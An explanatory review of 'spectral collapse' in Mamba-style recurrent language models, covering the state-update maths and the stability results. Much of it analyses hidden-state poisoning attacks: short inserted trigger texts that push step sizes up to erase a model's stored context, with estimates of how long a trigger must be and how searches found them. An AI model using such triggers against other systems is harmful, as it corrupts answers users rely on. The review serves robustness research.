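# Spectral collapse in recurrent language models under adversarial perturbation: what is known and how it is measured

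## What is a recurrent language model, and what is its spectrum?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. A recurrent language model reads the tokens in order and keeps what it has read in a state of fixed size. At each new token, recurrent models such as Mamba multiply this state by a matrix and then add a contribution from the token. The matrix's eigenvalues, together called its spectrum, determine how quickly older information fades. *SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) introduced the term "spectral collapse" for cases where hostile text drives these eigenvalues towards zero and the model loses what it had stored.

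Most large language models are Transformers, whose central component is attention. An attention layer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To produce its output for the current token, the layer compares that token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens and adds up their values, weighted by how well each key matches. The layer therefore has direct access to every earlier token. However, as Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, the store of keys and values grows linearly with the length of the text, and the computation grows with the square of the length because attention scores every pair of positions.

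A recurrent layer needs the same amount of memory after 100,000 tokens as after ten. Gu and Dao (2023) write in *Mamba* that attention does not compress the context at all, while a recurrent model is only as good as the summary held in its state. If that summary loses a piece of information, the layer cannot retrieve it from the earlier text.

### The state update

At each token t, a recurrent layer of this kind computes

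h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Here x_t is the layer's input at token t, and h_(t−1) is the hidden state after the previous token. The transition matrix A_t multiplies h_(t−1), B_t maps the input to a term that is added to the state, and C_t maps the new state h_t to the output y_t. In the lowest layer, x_t comes from the token itself. In higher layers, it is the output of the layer below, so it already contains information about earlier tokens.

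Applying the rule repeatedly multiplies token s's contribution to the state, B_s x_s, by every later transition matrix up to token t, which gives A_t A_(t−1) … A_(s+1) B_s x_s. The product of these transition matrices is the retention from token s to token t. If it is close to zero, C_t cannot recover token s's contribution.

### How Mamba sets the decay

Mamba applies the update separately to each channel, meaning each coordinate of its input vector, and gives every channel a small state of its own. It does not learn A_t directly. It learns a fixed matrix A and computes

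A_t = exp(Δ_t A)

where Δ_t is the step size, a positive number that depends on the current input. The matrix A is diagonal, so it has one number for each entry of the state and zeros elsewhere. Those numbers are negative by construction: in the form that Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, tabulate, each equals minus the exponential of a learned parameter. A positive step size times a negative number is negative, and the exponential of a negative number lies between 0 and 1. Every entry of the old state therefore shrinks at every token, and only the rate varies.

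Mamba computes the step size by applying a learned linear function to the input and passing the result through softplus, log(1 + e^z), which makes it positive. Gu and Dao start training with a baseline step size between 0.001 and 0.1. For a state entry with A = −1, a step of 0.001 keeps 99.9 per cent of the old value and a step of 0.1 keeps 90.5 per cent, while a step of 5 would keep 0.7 per cent. Since exponents add, the fraction kept over a stretch of text depends only on the sum of its step sizes, so one token with a step of 1 erases as much as a hundred tokens with a step of 0.01.

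The simplest case makes the role of the token plain. With a single state entry, A = −1 and B = 1, Gu and Dao show that the update becomes

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t−1) + g_t x_t

where g_t is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from x_t. This is the gate of older recurrent networks. When g_t is near 0 the layer ignores the token and keeps its state, and when g_t is near 1 it discards the state and keeps the token.

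Gu and Dao call this dependence on the input selectivity, and it is the main difference between Mamba and its predecessor S4, which applied the same A and B at every token. They tested it on selective copying, a task in which a model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random intervals among filler. In an otherwise identical network, the S4 layer scored 18.3 per cent and the selective layer 97.0 per cent. They also count the ability to reset the state as an advantage, for instance where one document ends and an unrelated one begins. The design therefore allows fast forgetting, which ordinary text can also trigger.

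The published equations and the released code differ in the second term of the update, which adds the input. In the Mamba paper's formula, the input weight levels off as the step size grows. According to *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026), the code for both Mamba and Mamba-2 uses the simpler weight Δ_t B_t, which keeps growing with the step size. With A = −1 and a step of 5, the published formula multiplies B_t by 0.99 and the code multiplies it by 5. A large step therefore erases most of the state in both versions, but the code gives the current token more weight. The decay A_t is the same in both.

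### Eigenvalues and the spectral radius

An eigenvalue of a matrix is a number λ for which some nonzero vector v satisfies Mv = λv: the matrix stretches or shrinks v by the factor λ without turning it. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues. For a diagonal matrix the eigenvalues are simply the entries on the diagonal. Take a state of two numbers and the transition matrix

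A_t = [0.99, 0; 0, 0.5]

with rows separated by the semicolon. Its eigenvalues are 0.99 and 0.5, and its spectral radius is 0.99. Start from the state (1, 1), apply the matrix ten times and add no input. The state is then about (0.904, 0.001). After a hundred applications the first number is still 0.37, while the second has fallen below 10^−30.

Small differences near 1 matter a great deal, because the factor acts again at every token:

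| Eigenvalue | Tokens until half is left | Tokens until a thousandth is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 693 | about 6,900 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 687 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 6 |

The spectral radius describes only the slowest-fading part of the state. In the two-number example, it is 0.99 even though half of the state disappears almost immediately. Some part of the state can last if, and only if, the spectral radius is high.

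### Mamba-2, gated linear attention and delta-rule layers

Later designs keep the update but change the shape of the transition matrix. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) introduced Mamba-2, which reduces the diagonal to a single decay number, α_t, so the matrix becomes α_t I, where I is the identity matrix. Mamba-2 also groups channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128 channels, that share this number. In a head with 64 channels and 128 state entries per channel, α_t multiplies 8,192 stored numbers. Dao and Gu accepted a slight loss of expressive power in return for much faster training.

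The other layers are easiest to understand if the state is treated as a matrix S that stores associations between keys and values. Adding the product v_t k_tᵀ to S stores the value v_t under the key k_t, and multiplying S by a query returns the values whose keys resemble the query. S can hold only as many cleanly separable pairs as a key has dimensions. Any more pairs interfere with each other, so a fixed-size state loses detail even without decay.

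Gated linear attention gives each dimension of the key its own decay factor. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training*, compute these factors from the current input and then take the sixteenth root, which pushes them towards 1. A raw gate value of 0.5 becomes 0.958, so the layer forgets slowly unless the input makes the raw value very small.

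Delta-rule layers erase by content. Before writing, the layer looks up the value stored under the current key, removes a share β_t of it, and writes the same share of the new value:

S_t = S_(t−1) (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

With β_t = 1 and a key of length one, the new value fully replaces the old one, and associations under orthogonal keys don't change. DeltaNet uses this rule alone. Gated DeltaNet (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024, *Gated Delta Networks*) also multiplies the old state by a decay factor α_t, so it can clear the whole state as well as replace a single association. Kimi Delta Attention uses a separate decay factor for each key dimension. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that setting these factors equal recovers Gated DeltaNet's form of forgetting.

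The eigenvalues follow from the formulas, here for keys of length one:

| Layer | Matrix applied to the old state | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | diagonal, entries exp(Δ_t A_i) | the entries |
| Mamba-2 | α_t I | all equal to α_t |
| Gated linear attention | diagonal, entries of α_t | the entries |
| DeltaNet | I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ | one equal to 1 − β_t, the rest 1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) | one equal to α_t (1 − β_t), the rest α_t |
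| Kimi Delta Attention | Diag(α_t) (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) | between 0 and the largest entry of α_t |

The same spectral radius can therefore mean different things in different models. In Mamba-2, it describes the whole state of a head. In DeltaNet, it is 1 at every token, even one that completely erases one association.

The 2024 Gated DeltaNet paper reports retrieval tests that show the practical effect of decay in models with 1.3 billion parameters. In recalling a pass key from an 8,000-token text, DeltaNet scored 98.8 per cent, Gated DeltaNet 91.8 and Mamba-2 30.4. In finding a number in a 4,000-token text, DeltaNet scored 18.6 per cent, Gated DeltaNet 92.2 and Mamba-2 56.2. This pattern is consistent with the paper's explanation that Mamba-2's uniform decay gradually erases the item to be recalled, while DeltaNet, which has no decay, cannot clear irrelevant information from its memory.

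All the eigenvalues in the table lie between 0 and 1, which limits what the models can compute. Grazzi and colleagues proved that a finite-precision linear recurrent model whose transition matrices have only non-negative real eigenvalues cannot tell whether the number of ones in an arbitrarily long sequence is odd or even. They therefore allowed eigenvalues between −1 and 1. Mamba-3 uses complex eigenvalues, which rotate the state as well as shrinking it. The spectral radius covers these cases because it uses the eigenvalues' absolute values. An entry multiplied by −0.99 at every token changes sign each time but fades as slowly as one multiplied by 0.99.

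### Hybrid models

A hybrid model combines recurrent layers with attention layers. The layers usually alternate at set intervals, a design that *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) calls inter-layer. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, has 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and 8 attention layers. A parallel hybrid runs both mechanisms side by side within one layer. *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Falcon-H1, which adds the output of a Mamba-2 component to that of an attention component. In both designs, the few attention components preserve direct access to earlier tokens, and the recurrent ones reduce memory use.

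The recurrent layers in hybrid models lose old content at very different rates. In *DASC*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the weights of three models to estimate the decay factor, which is the fraction of old content kept at each token. The median was 0.471 across the channels of Kimi-Linear, 0.969 across the heads of Qwen3-Next and 0.942 across the channels of Kimi-K3. By the arithmetic of the first table, decay alone would reduce the old content of the median channel or head to a thousandth after about 9, 219 and 116 tokens respectively. These estimates assume one typical gate input for each model, so they do not describe its response to any particular token. On real text, the estimates ranked the channels or heads in much the same order as the observed decay, with median rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.90, but this does not confirm the absolute values.

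### What counts as a perturbation of text

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input that is meant to make the model fail. An attacker can shift every pixel of an image by an amount too small to see, but the smallest possible change to text is to insert, delete or replace one token. The natural measure of a text perturbation's size is therefore the number of tokens changed. In a selective layer, changing even one token can produce a very different step size.

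*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) studies attacks that insert a short piece of text, the trigger, between the passage that holds the needed information and the question about it. The passage stays intact, so an attention layer can still read it, but a recurrent layer has only what remains in its state. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore expected hybrid models, which have both kinds of layer, to resist better. One experiment used triggers of six tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, which allows about 10^28 combinations, so an attacker has to search selectively or write the trigger by hand.

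Two other kinds of attack bypass the text. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in State-Space Models* (Parmar, 2026) separates adversarial tokens from attacks on the state transition, which it uses to cover both direct edits to the hidden state and corruption of the weights. An edit to the state requires access to the running system and lasts only as long as the state retains it. Corrupted weights affect every input until someone restores them. An attacker who uses text only needs to get words into the prompt, but can reach only the states that some sequence of tokens produces. An experiment that edits the hidden state directly may therefore show a weakness that no text can exploit. Experimenters can also make these edits as small as they like, which lets them measure how fast a tiny difference grows or fades. Changing a token alters the decay, the input weight and the output weight together,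 by amounts the attacker cannot scale down.

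## What is spectral collapse, and how can a few tokens cause it?

Bonetto coined the term "spectral collapse" in March 2026 for an attack that uses tokens with large step sizes to push the spectral radius towards zero. Bonetto treats the attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker chooses text that minimises the sum of the spectral radii over its tokens while the model's output still looks normal. In the main demonstration, the average radius fell from 0.98 to 0.32.

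Other researchers use different names for this weakness. Le Mercier and colleagues, whose attack Bonetto builds on, write that a trigger drives the layer into a "contracting regime" and overwrites its state. Parmar calls a very large step size "state erase" and a very small one "state freeze". A frozen state keeps its old content when new text arrives, so its spectral radius is close to 1 and it does not count as spectral collapse. Parmar also uses "spectral attack" for something different, a disturbance concentrated at the frequencies that a layer amplifies most.

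"Spectral collapse" had other meanings before 2026. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) uses the term for a network that can no longer learn new tasks because too many eigenvalues of a matrix governing its training have become small. *How to Tame Your LLM* (2025) uses it for a system whose long-run behaviour depends on only a few leading eigenvalues. Neither paper is about an attack on a recurrent layer's memory.

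### How it differs from rank collapse

Rank collapse is an older and better-studied problem with a similar name. The vectors that represent different tokens become more alike with each layer of a deep network, until they are almost indistinguishable. *Lambda-Skip Connections* (Arangath Joseph, Zeilinger and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory of rank collapse from Transformers to state-space models.

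They measure it by subtracting the average token vector from each token's vector and taking the square root of the sum of all squared differences. Two tokens with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1. If a later layer turns these into (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), the score is 0.2, and identical vectors score 0. The rank of the matrix of token vectors would be a poor measure because the matrix almost always has full rank after any finite number of layers.

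Rank collapse develops with depth and can occur without an attacker, while spectral collapse happens within a single layer as it processes the text. Arangath Joseph and colleagues write a recurrent layer as a table of weights. Each weight measures how much an earlier token contributes to a later token's output, and it includes the retention between the two tokens as a factor. If retention fell to zero, each token's output would depend on that token alone. Complete spectral collapse would therefore stop the layer from mixing tokens, whereas rank collapse comes from mixing them repeatedly.

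### A worked example

Take a state with a single entry and A = −1. A token with step size Δ then multiplies the old state by e^(−Δ).

| Step size | Share kept after one token | Share kept after ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98% | 82% |
| 1.14 | 32% | 0.001% |

These two rows match the spectral radii of 0.98 and 0.32 in Bonetto's demonstration. Ten tokens at the higher step size erase the state almost completely. A single token with a step size of 11.4 would do the same, since only the sum of the step sizes matters.

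Bonetto illustrates the compounding with a similar calculation, 0.3^10 ≈ 0.000006, and attributes the loss to a small shift in the step size. The arithmetic is right, but the shift from 0.02 to 1.14 is large, a 57-fold increase. A small shift, such as from 0.02 to 0.03, would lower the share that survives ten tokens only from 82 to 74 per cent.

Such a large jump is still possible because of softplus, the function that makes the step size positive. To move the step size from 0.02 to 1.14, the input to softplus must rise from about −3.9 to 0.75. The output grows almost exponentially at the low end of this range, so a moderate change in the input multiplies the step size many times. Above about 1, the output grows roughly in line with the input, and a step size of 11.4 needs an input of about 11.4.

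Whether a model's vocabulary contains tokens that produce such inputs is an empirical question. Bonetto argues that such tokens must exist, but the last step of the argument does not follow. The spectral radius varies continuously with the step size, so some step size yields any chosen radius between 0 and 1. Bonetto then assumes that the model's learned functions are injective, meaning that different inputs give different outputs, and concludes that some text produces the required step size. But an injective function can still miss the required value, and a finite vocabulary offers only finitely many values in the first layer.

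Parmar tried to test the idea by searching for small input changes that would raise or lower the step size. The search and a random baseline gave identical results, with no erased states in any condition. The test model did not compute its step sizes from the input, so the attack could not change them, and Parmar calls the result inconclusive.

### Why a shrinking state can look like amplification

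Accounts of these attacks describe the state as collapsing and also describe the attack's effect as growing. Both can be true, because they compare different things. Suppose that the single-entry state holds +1 after one passage and −1 after another. Ten ordinary tokens follow, each with a step size of 0.02 and an input of 0. Alternatively, ten trigger tokens follow, each with a step size of 1.14 and an input of 2. Using the gated form of the update, in which the layer replaces a fraction of the old state with the input, the final states are:

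| State after the passage | After ten ordinary tokens | After ten trigger tokens |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.82 | 2.00 |
| −1 | −0.82 | 2.00 |

After the ordinary tokens, the states for the two passages are 1.64 apart, which is far enough for a later layer to distinguish the passages. After the trigger, the states are about 0.00002 apart, and this loss of difference is the collapse. Each state has also moved far from where it was after the ordinary tokens, by 1.18 for the first passage and 2.82 for the second, because the old content has shrunk and the trigger's content has replaced it.

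A large step size both erases more of the old state and writes more of the current token's input into it. In this example, ordinary tokens write 2 per cent of their input into the state and trigger tokens write 68 per cent. The term "spectral collapse" describes only the erasing, since the eigenvalues do not depend on what the token writes.

The same contraction can be desirable in a different setting. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, studies when a small classifier that flags harmful text will give the same output despite slight changes to its input. The paper cites neither Bonetto nor Le Mercier and colleagues. Its classifier multiplies the state by the same matrix at every token. If that matrix is a single number a between 0 and 1, and each token's contribution can change by at most d, the state changes by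 at most d/(1 − a). Stronger forgetting, meaning a smaller a, tightens this guarantee, from 50d at a = 0.98 to about 1.5d at a = 0.32.

Thapliyal trained one classifier with a penalty that kept the matrix's largest row sum of absolute values just below 1, and another without the penalty, whose largest row sum reached 1.09. For one small disturbance size, the method could guarantee that the classification would not change for 59 per cent of correctly classified examples with the penalty and 41 per cent without it.

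This guarantee does not apply to Mamba, even though Mamba's transition matrices all shrink the state. The guarantee assumes that the attacker can change what a token adds to the state but not the matrix that multiplies the old state, whereas in Mamba a new token changes both.

### How long a trigger has to be

One token may not have a large enough step size to erase the state alone. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore derive how many tokens are enough. Their argument needs three quantities:

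- |h| is the size of the state before the trigger.
- r is a number below 1 such that every token available for the trigger reduces the size of the old state to at most r times what it was.
- m is the largest contribution that any of these tokens can add to the state.

After L trigger tokens, the old state has a size of at most r^L |h|. The attacker chooses the last token so that it contributes m. No later trigger token shrinks this contribution, so it enters the final state in full. The old content is smaller than this contribution when

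r^L |h| < m

Taking logarithms and dividing by log r, which is negative, gives

L > log(|h|/m) / (−log r)

The required length depends heavily on r and only weakly on the size of the old state:

| r | Tokens needed if \|h\|/m = 100 | Tokens needed if \|h\|/m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 88 |
| 0.98 | 228 | 456 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 9,206 |

The derivation gives no measured values for r, |h| or m, so these lengths are only illustrations. A ratio of 100 assumes a fairly large old state. If each ordinary token contributed m in the same direction and the layer kept 99 per cent of its state at each token, the state would level off at 100m. Ordinary tokens usually have smaller step sizes than trigger tokens and add less to the state, which would lower the ratio.

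The formula describes when new content outweighs old content, which is a weaker condition than erasure. With r = 0.5 and a ratio of 100, the old content after seven tokens can still be 78 per cent as large as the last token's contribution. It takes 14 tokens to bring it below 1 per cent. Contributions from earlier trigger tokens could also partly cancel the last token's, unless they all point the same way, so the trigger's total contribution might not outweigh the old state even when the last token's does.

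The argument also applies to ordinary text, which is a more basic limitation. Every Mamba token multiplies every state entry by a number below 1. Because the vocabulary is finite, the first layer has some r below 1 that covers all tokens, so any sufficiently long text will satisfy the formula. An attack trigger must satisfy it in a handful of tokens, while ordinary text takes hundreds or thousands. The derivation shows what follows if a model has tokens with a small r, but it does not show that any model has them.

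It also treats the transition matrix as a function of the token alone, but in higher layers the same token's step size can be large or small depending on the text before it.

### The slowest channel sets the rate

For a diagonal matrix, the entry with the largest magnitude determines both r and the spectral radius. One large entry can therefore keep both high while the layer loses most of its memory.

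Mamba's design makes this likely, because its channels start from different baseline step sizes. In the basic form of the algorithm, Gu and Dao compute one number from the token and send it to all channels. Each channel adds its own learned offset and applies softplus. Consider two channels with A = −1 whose step sizes are 0.001 and 0.1 when the token's number is 0, and suppose that a trigger token raises this number to 5:

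| Baseline step size | Step size under the trigger | Share kept after one trigger token | Share kept after six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.14 | 87% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 2.81 | 6% | less than 0.00001% |

After six tokens, the faster channel has lost everything, while the slower one keeps almost half of its content. The pair's spectral radius is 0.87, far above the 0.32 in Bonetto's demonstration. At that radius, the trigger-length formula gives 34 tokens for a ratio of 100, even though half of the memory is gone after two or three.

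How much this matters depends on where the model keeps the information it needs. The model may still answer correctly if that information is in the slow channel, but if it is in the fast channel, the model forgets it without a spectral collapse.

Bonetto accepts that an attack might damage memory without lowering the spectral radius, either by changing the alignment of the eigenvectors or by corrupting particular parts of the state. An attacker cannot change the alignment in Mamba, because the eigenvectors of a diagonal matrix are fixed. The attacker could still corrupt particular parts of the state, as in the simple two-channel example.

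### The extension to Mamba-2

Le Mercier and colleagues show that their derivation still holds for Mamba-2, where each head has a single decay number, if r covers the slowest head instead of the slowest entry. A decay number near zero wipes a whole head at once, so no slow entry within it can survive, but the attacker needs tokens that produce small decay numbers in many heads together. If one head keeps 10 per cent of its state at each token and another keeps 98 per cent, seven tokens leave a ten-millionth of the first head's content and 87 per cent of the second's.

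Theory alone does not settle whether Mamba or Mamba-2 is more robust. Le Mercier and colleagues say that an attack on Mamba-2 must affect many heads, a constraint that the original Mamba lacks. But Mamba-2 has far fewer decay rates to affect, because the channels in each head share one step size. Mamba may still be easier to attack if its step sizes rise together, as they do in the basic algorithm, where one number affects every channel. Le Mercier and colleagues also wrote seven triggers by hand and tried them in a memory test, which asks true-or-false questions about a passage that comes before the trigger. The hand-written triggers that harmed Mamba had mixed effects on Mamba-2, but a search found others that reduced Mamba-2 to guessing.

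### Overwriting the first layer

Le Mercier and colleagues tested the theory on the first layer of a Mamba model. They computed the layer's state after a passage followed by a trigger, and again after the trigger alone. They compared the two states by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. A value near 1 means the state is almost the same whether or not the passage comes before the trigger.

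The paper reports a simple search for six-token triggers with 100 random seeds. The best trigger reached a similarity of 0.997, and from the second token onwards the results improved roughly exponentially, as the theory predicts. The reported seeds are slightly inconsistent, because the paper gives their range as 42 to 141, but four of the ten best triggers it lists, including the best one, come from seeds between 4 and 35.

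A cosine similarity of 0.997 does not rule out some memory of the passage. It corresponds to an angle of about 4.4 degrees, so the difference between the two states is at least 7.7 per cent as large as the state that the trigger produces alone. Cosine similarity gives most weight to the largest entries. Channels with large step sizes tend to receive the largest updates and decay the fastest, so they can dominate the comparison while slower channels retain information about the passage. The reported test also has no control with six tokens of ordinary text, which would show how much of the similarity is specific to the trigger.

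### Why overwriting the first layer is not enough

A more powerful search raised the first-layer similarity above 0.998 in every run. Most of the triggers it found harmed memory less than the hand-written phrases, even though they overwrote the first layer more thoroughly, which is evidence against overwriting this layer as the cause of the forgetting. One exception, which contained a special end-of-document marker, reduced Mamba to guessing. The same trigger also disabled a Transformer of similar size, so its effect cannot come from recurrence alone.

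Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that overwriting the first layer is necessary but not sufficient. Their results support the claim that it is not sufficient. To show that it is necessary, they would have to find that triggers fail whenever the first layer keeps its content, and the comparison with hand-written phrases is, if anything, evidence against this. A trigger could leave much of the first layer's state intact and still produce large step sizes in later layers, where the inputs are different.

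They propose a two-stage process. The trigger first saturates the first layer's state, then produces unusually large outputs in layers 28 to 37, which corrupt the information passing through the middle of the network. As evidence, they report a correlation of −0.97 between the size of layer 29's output and the model's score on the memory test.

The paper's tables do not reproduce this figure. Across the clean condition and the seven hand-written triggers, the published sizes and scores give correlations between −0.10 and −0.40, depending on which defensive instructions the prompt included. Much of the difference between these values and the reported one comes from a single trigger. The paper explains that a decoding error can make correct answers to this trigger look invalid and reduce its score to zero. Replacing the trigger's corrected score with zero gives −0.97 for one of the four versions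 of the prompt, so the reported correlation may predate the correction.

A search for triggers that directly maximised the size of layer 29's output gives better support for the second stage. The best trigger it found did more damage than six of the seven hand-written ones. But changing the text alters many parts of the network at once, including step sizes in every layer. Le Mercier and colleagues note that a causal test would have to keep the text fixed and rescale only layer 29's output.

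## When do small perturbations grow instead of fading?

Spectral collapse makes two states that started far apart almost identical. Earlier recurrent networks could also have the opposite problem, in which two almost identical states drift far apart. Mamba's design prevents this within a layer if only the state changes and the later inputs stay the same, but other kinds of change can still grow.

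### Vanishing and exploding changes

A classical recurrent network updates its state by a nonlinear rule such as

h_t = tanh(W h_(t−1) + U x_t)

where W and U are learned matrices and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The update multiplies a small change in h_(t−1) by W and then by the slopes of tanh, which are at most 1. Over n tokens, the change goes through n such multiplications. If each one enlarges it by a factor of 1.1, it is 117 times as large after 50 tokens. If each one multiplies it by 0.9, half a per cent remains.

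Training relies on the same product, because the gradient carries the error at a late token back to the early ones. *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent Is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) showed that a network must shrink small disturbances to its state to store information robustly, but that this also makes the gradient from a late error to an early input shrink exponentially.

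Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2013), in *On the Difficulty of Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, related vanishing and exploding gradients to the largest singular value of the recurrent weight matrix W, the greatest factor by which W can stretch a vector. In a tanh network, gradients must vanish if this value is below 1 and can explode only if it is above 1. Even then they may not explode, because the slopes of tanh can offset the stretching by W.

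Gates alone do not prevent small perturbations from growing. *A Recurrent Neural Network without Chaos* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2017) showed that two widely used gated networks, the LSTM and the GRU, can behave chaotically even without input. It also introduced a gated network whose state decays to zero when the input stops. This network predicted words about as well as the other two, which suggests that a language model doesn't need chaotic dynamics. Mamba's state also decays to zero without input.

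### The Lyapunov exponent

The Lyapunov exponent measures the average rate at which two nearby states separate or converge:

λ = lim (1/T) log ‖J_T … J_2 J_1‖, as T goes to infinity

J_t is the matrix that multiplies a tiny change in the state at step t, and the double bars denote the largest factor by which the product can stretch a vector. A constant factor of 1.1 per step gives an exponent of 0.095, and a factor of 0.9 gives −0.105. If the exponent is 0, a difference can persist indefinitely.

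For a Mamba state with a single entry, J_t is the decay A_t, so the exponent is the average logarithm of the decay. The spectral radii of 0.98 and 0.32 from Bonetto's demonstration correspond to exponents of −0.02 and −1.14. Spectral collapse therefore makes a layer more stable by this measure, even though the layer retains almost nothing.

The exponent is a long-run average, so it may not reflect temporary growth. Suppose a difference grows tenfold at each of the first five tokens and then shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at every later token. The exponent is −0.105, but the difference reaches 100,000 times its original size. It then takes about 110 tokens to shrink back, and the model may have produced its answer by then.

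### Why a change to the state alone fades

Take two copies of a Mamba layer that hold different states and receive the same inputs from then on. Both copies use the same transition matrices and add the same terms. Subtracting one update from the other leaves

d_t = A_t d_(t−1)

where d_t is the difference between the states. Every entry of A_t lies between 0 and 1, so every entry of the difference shrinks at every token. This holds for large differences as well as small ones, because the update is linear in the state.

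The result also applies to a layer inside a complete model, as long as the text stays fixed. If someone edits the state of layer 5, layers 1 to 4 still compute the same outputs, so layer 5 receives the same inputs.

Eigenvalues below 1 would not be enough if the matrices were not diagonal. Consider

M_1 = [0.5, 2; 0, 0.5] and M_2 = [0.5, 0; 2, 0.5]

The matrices M_1 and M_2 each have a spectral radius of 0.5, but their product M_2 M_1 has a spectral radius of about 4.49. A system that alternates between them would make some differences grow without limit. *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness* describes this as a risk when the matrices depend on the input. Mamba avoids it because its matrices are diagonal and so act on each entry separately.

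Delta-rule layers require a different argument because their matrices are not diagonal and their keys change direction from token to token. With a key of length one and β_t between 0 and 1, the matrix I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ shrinks the part of a vector that lies along the key and leaves the rest unchanged, so neither one such matrix nor a product of them can lengthen a vector. This remains true if the matrices are multiplied by decay factors of at most 1, or if β_t can be as large as 2, which lets the eigenvalue along the key fall as low as −1.

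The key's length matters because the eigenvalue along the key is 1 − β_t|k_t|². If |k_t|² were 3 and β_t were 1, the eigenvalue would be −2, and the layer would double the size of any difference in that direction. Even with unit keys, a difference may not fade. DeltaNet, for example, keeps any difference perpendicular to all later keys.

A shrinking difference in the state can still produce a growing difference in the output, because the output weight C_t changes from token to token. If a state difference of 0.5 is multiplied by an output weight of 0.1, the output changes by 0.05. If the state difference shrinks to 0.4 by the next token but the output weight there is 3, the output changes by 1.2.

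### How changes can still grow

Many small changes can accumulate even though each one fades. As in the bound for Thapliyal's classifier, the same small change e at every token can shift a state with a fixed decay of 0.98 by 50e. Independent random changes of the same typical size partly cancel and shift it by only about 5e, so a coordinated disturbance can have about ten times the effect of random noise.

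If perturbations never faded, T of them, each of size at most e, could add up to Te, which grows linearly with T. *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness* proves that bounded inputs to Mamba's selective update produce bounded outputs, and derives robustness bounds that grow linearly with sequence length. Linear growth is much slower than exponential, but a linear bound may still be too loose to be useful over 100,000 tokens.

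The second route is the token's control over B_t, C_t and the step size. In the gated form of the update, suppose the old state is −10, the input is 0 and the gate g_t is the logistic function of the input, so the gate is 0.5 and the new state is −5. If the input rises to 0.01, the gate rises to 0.5025 and the new state becomes −4.97. The state has changed by 0.03, three times as much as the input. With the gate fixed at 0.5, it would have changed by only 0.005.

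This amplification grows with the size of the old state, because the gate controls how much of that state the layer discards. With an old state of −1,000, the same small change in the input would have an effect about 250 times as large as the change itself. If the later inputs to the layer are unchanged, the enlarged difference then fades as usual.

In a deep model, a perturbed layer passes altered outputs to the layer above at every later token, and these change that layer's step sizes. If each of 48 layers enlarged a difference by 10 per cent, the last would output a difference 97 times as large as the original. Each Mamba block also contains a short convolution and multiplies its recurrent output by a second gate.

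According to *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (2026), the recurrence is stable on its own, but this mixture of components makes stability hard to prove for the whole network. A proof would need a Lipschitz bound, a constant that limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. The paper outlines how to derive one but leaves a complete stability analysis to later work.

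A small perturbation can also grow through the text a model generates. Suppose the model always picks the token with the highest score, and the top two candidates score 5.00 and 4.99. A tiny change can reverse their order. The model then receives a different token as its next input, which can change every later step size. The argument for fading no longer applies after that, because the perturbed and unperturbed copies are processing different texts.

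### Is Mamba Lyapunov-stable?

Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024) used the Lyapunov exponent to study whether Mamba and Mamba-2 can be trained safely at reduced numerical precision, since small rounding differences might grow from token to token. In *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, they proved that the exponent of a Mamba layer is never positive and concluded that small changes to a state and its current input do not grow exponentially over later tokens. A second theorem extends this to the layer's outputs.

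For a change to the state, the result follows from the diagonal transition matrices. For a change to the input, the theorem bounds the difference after N tokens by a constant times ε exp(Nζ), where ε is the size of the change and ζ is at most 0. But the constant can be large, because it must cover the initial jump when an input changes the step size. The theorem also applies only to a change at a single moment, whereas rounding disturbs the inputs at every token, so rounding errors can accumulate.

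Halloran and colleagues tested the practical consequences on pretrained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, at full precision and in two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16. They defined divergence as the difference in accuracy between full and 16-bit precision, averaged over prompts with zero, one, three and five worked examples. They compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of Transformers trained on the same text, and fine-tuned OpenELM, another Transformer family.

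| Test | Mamba | Pythia | OpenELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models, FP16 | 0.10 | 0.13 | – |
| Pretrained models, BF16 | 0.48 | 0.41 | – |
| After fine-tuning, FP16 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| After fine-tuning, BF16 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

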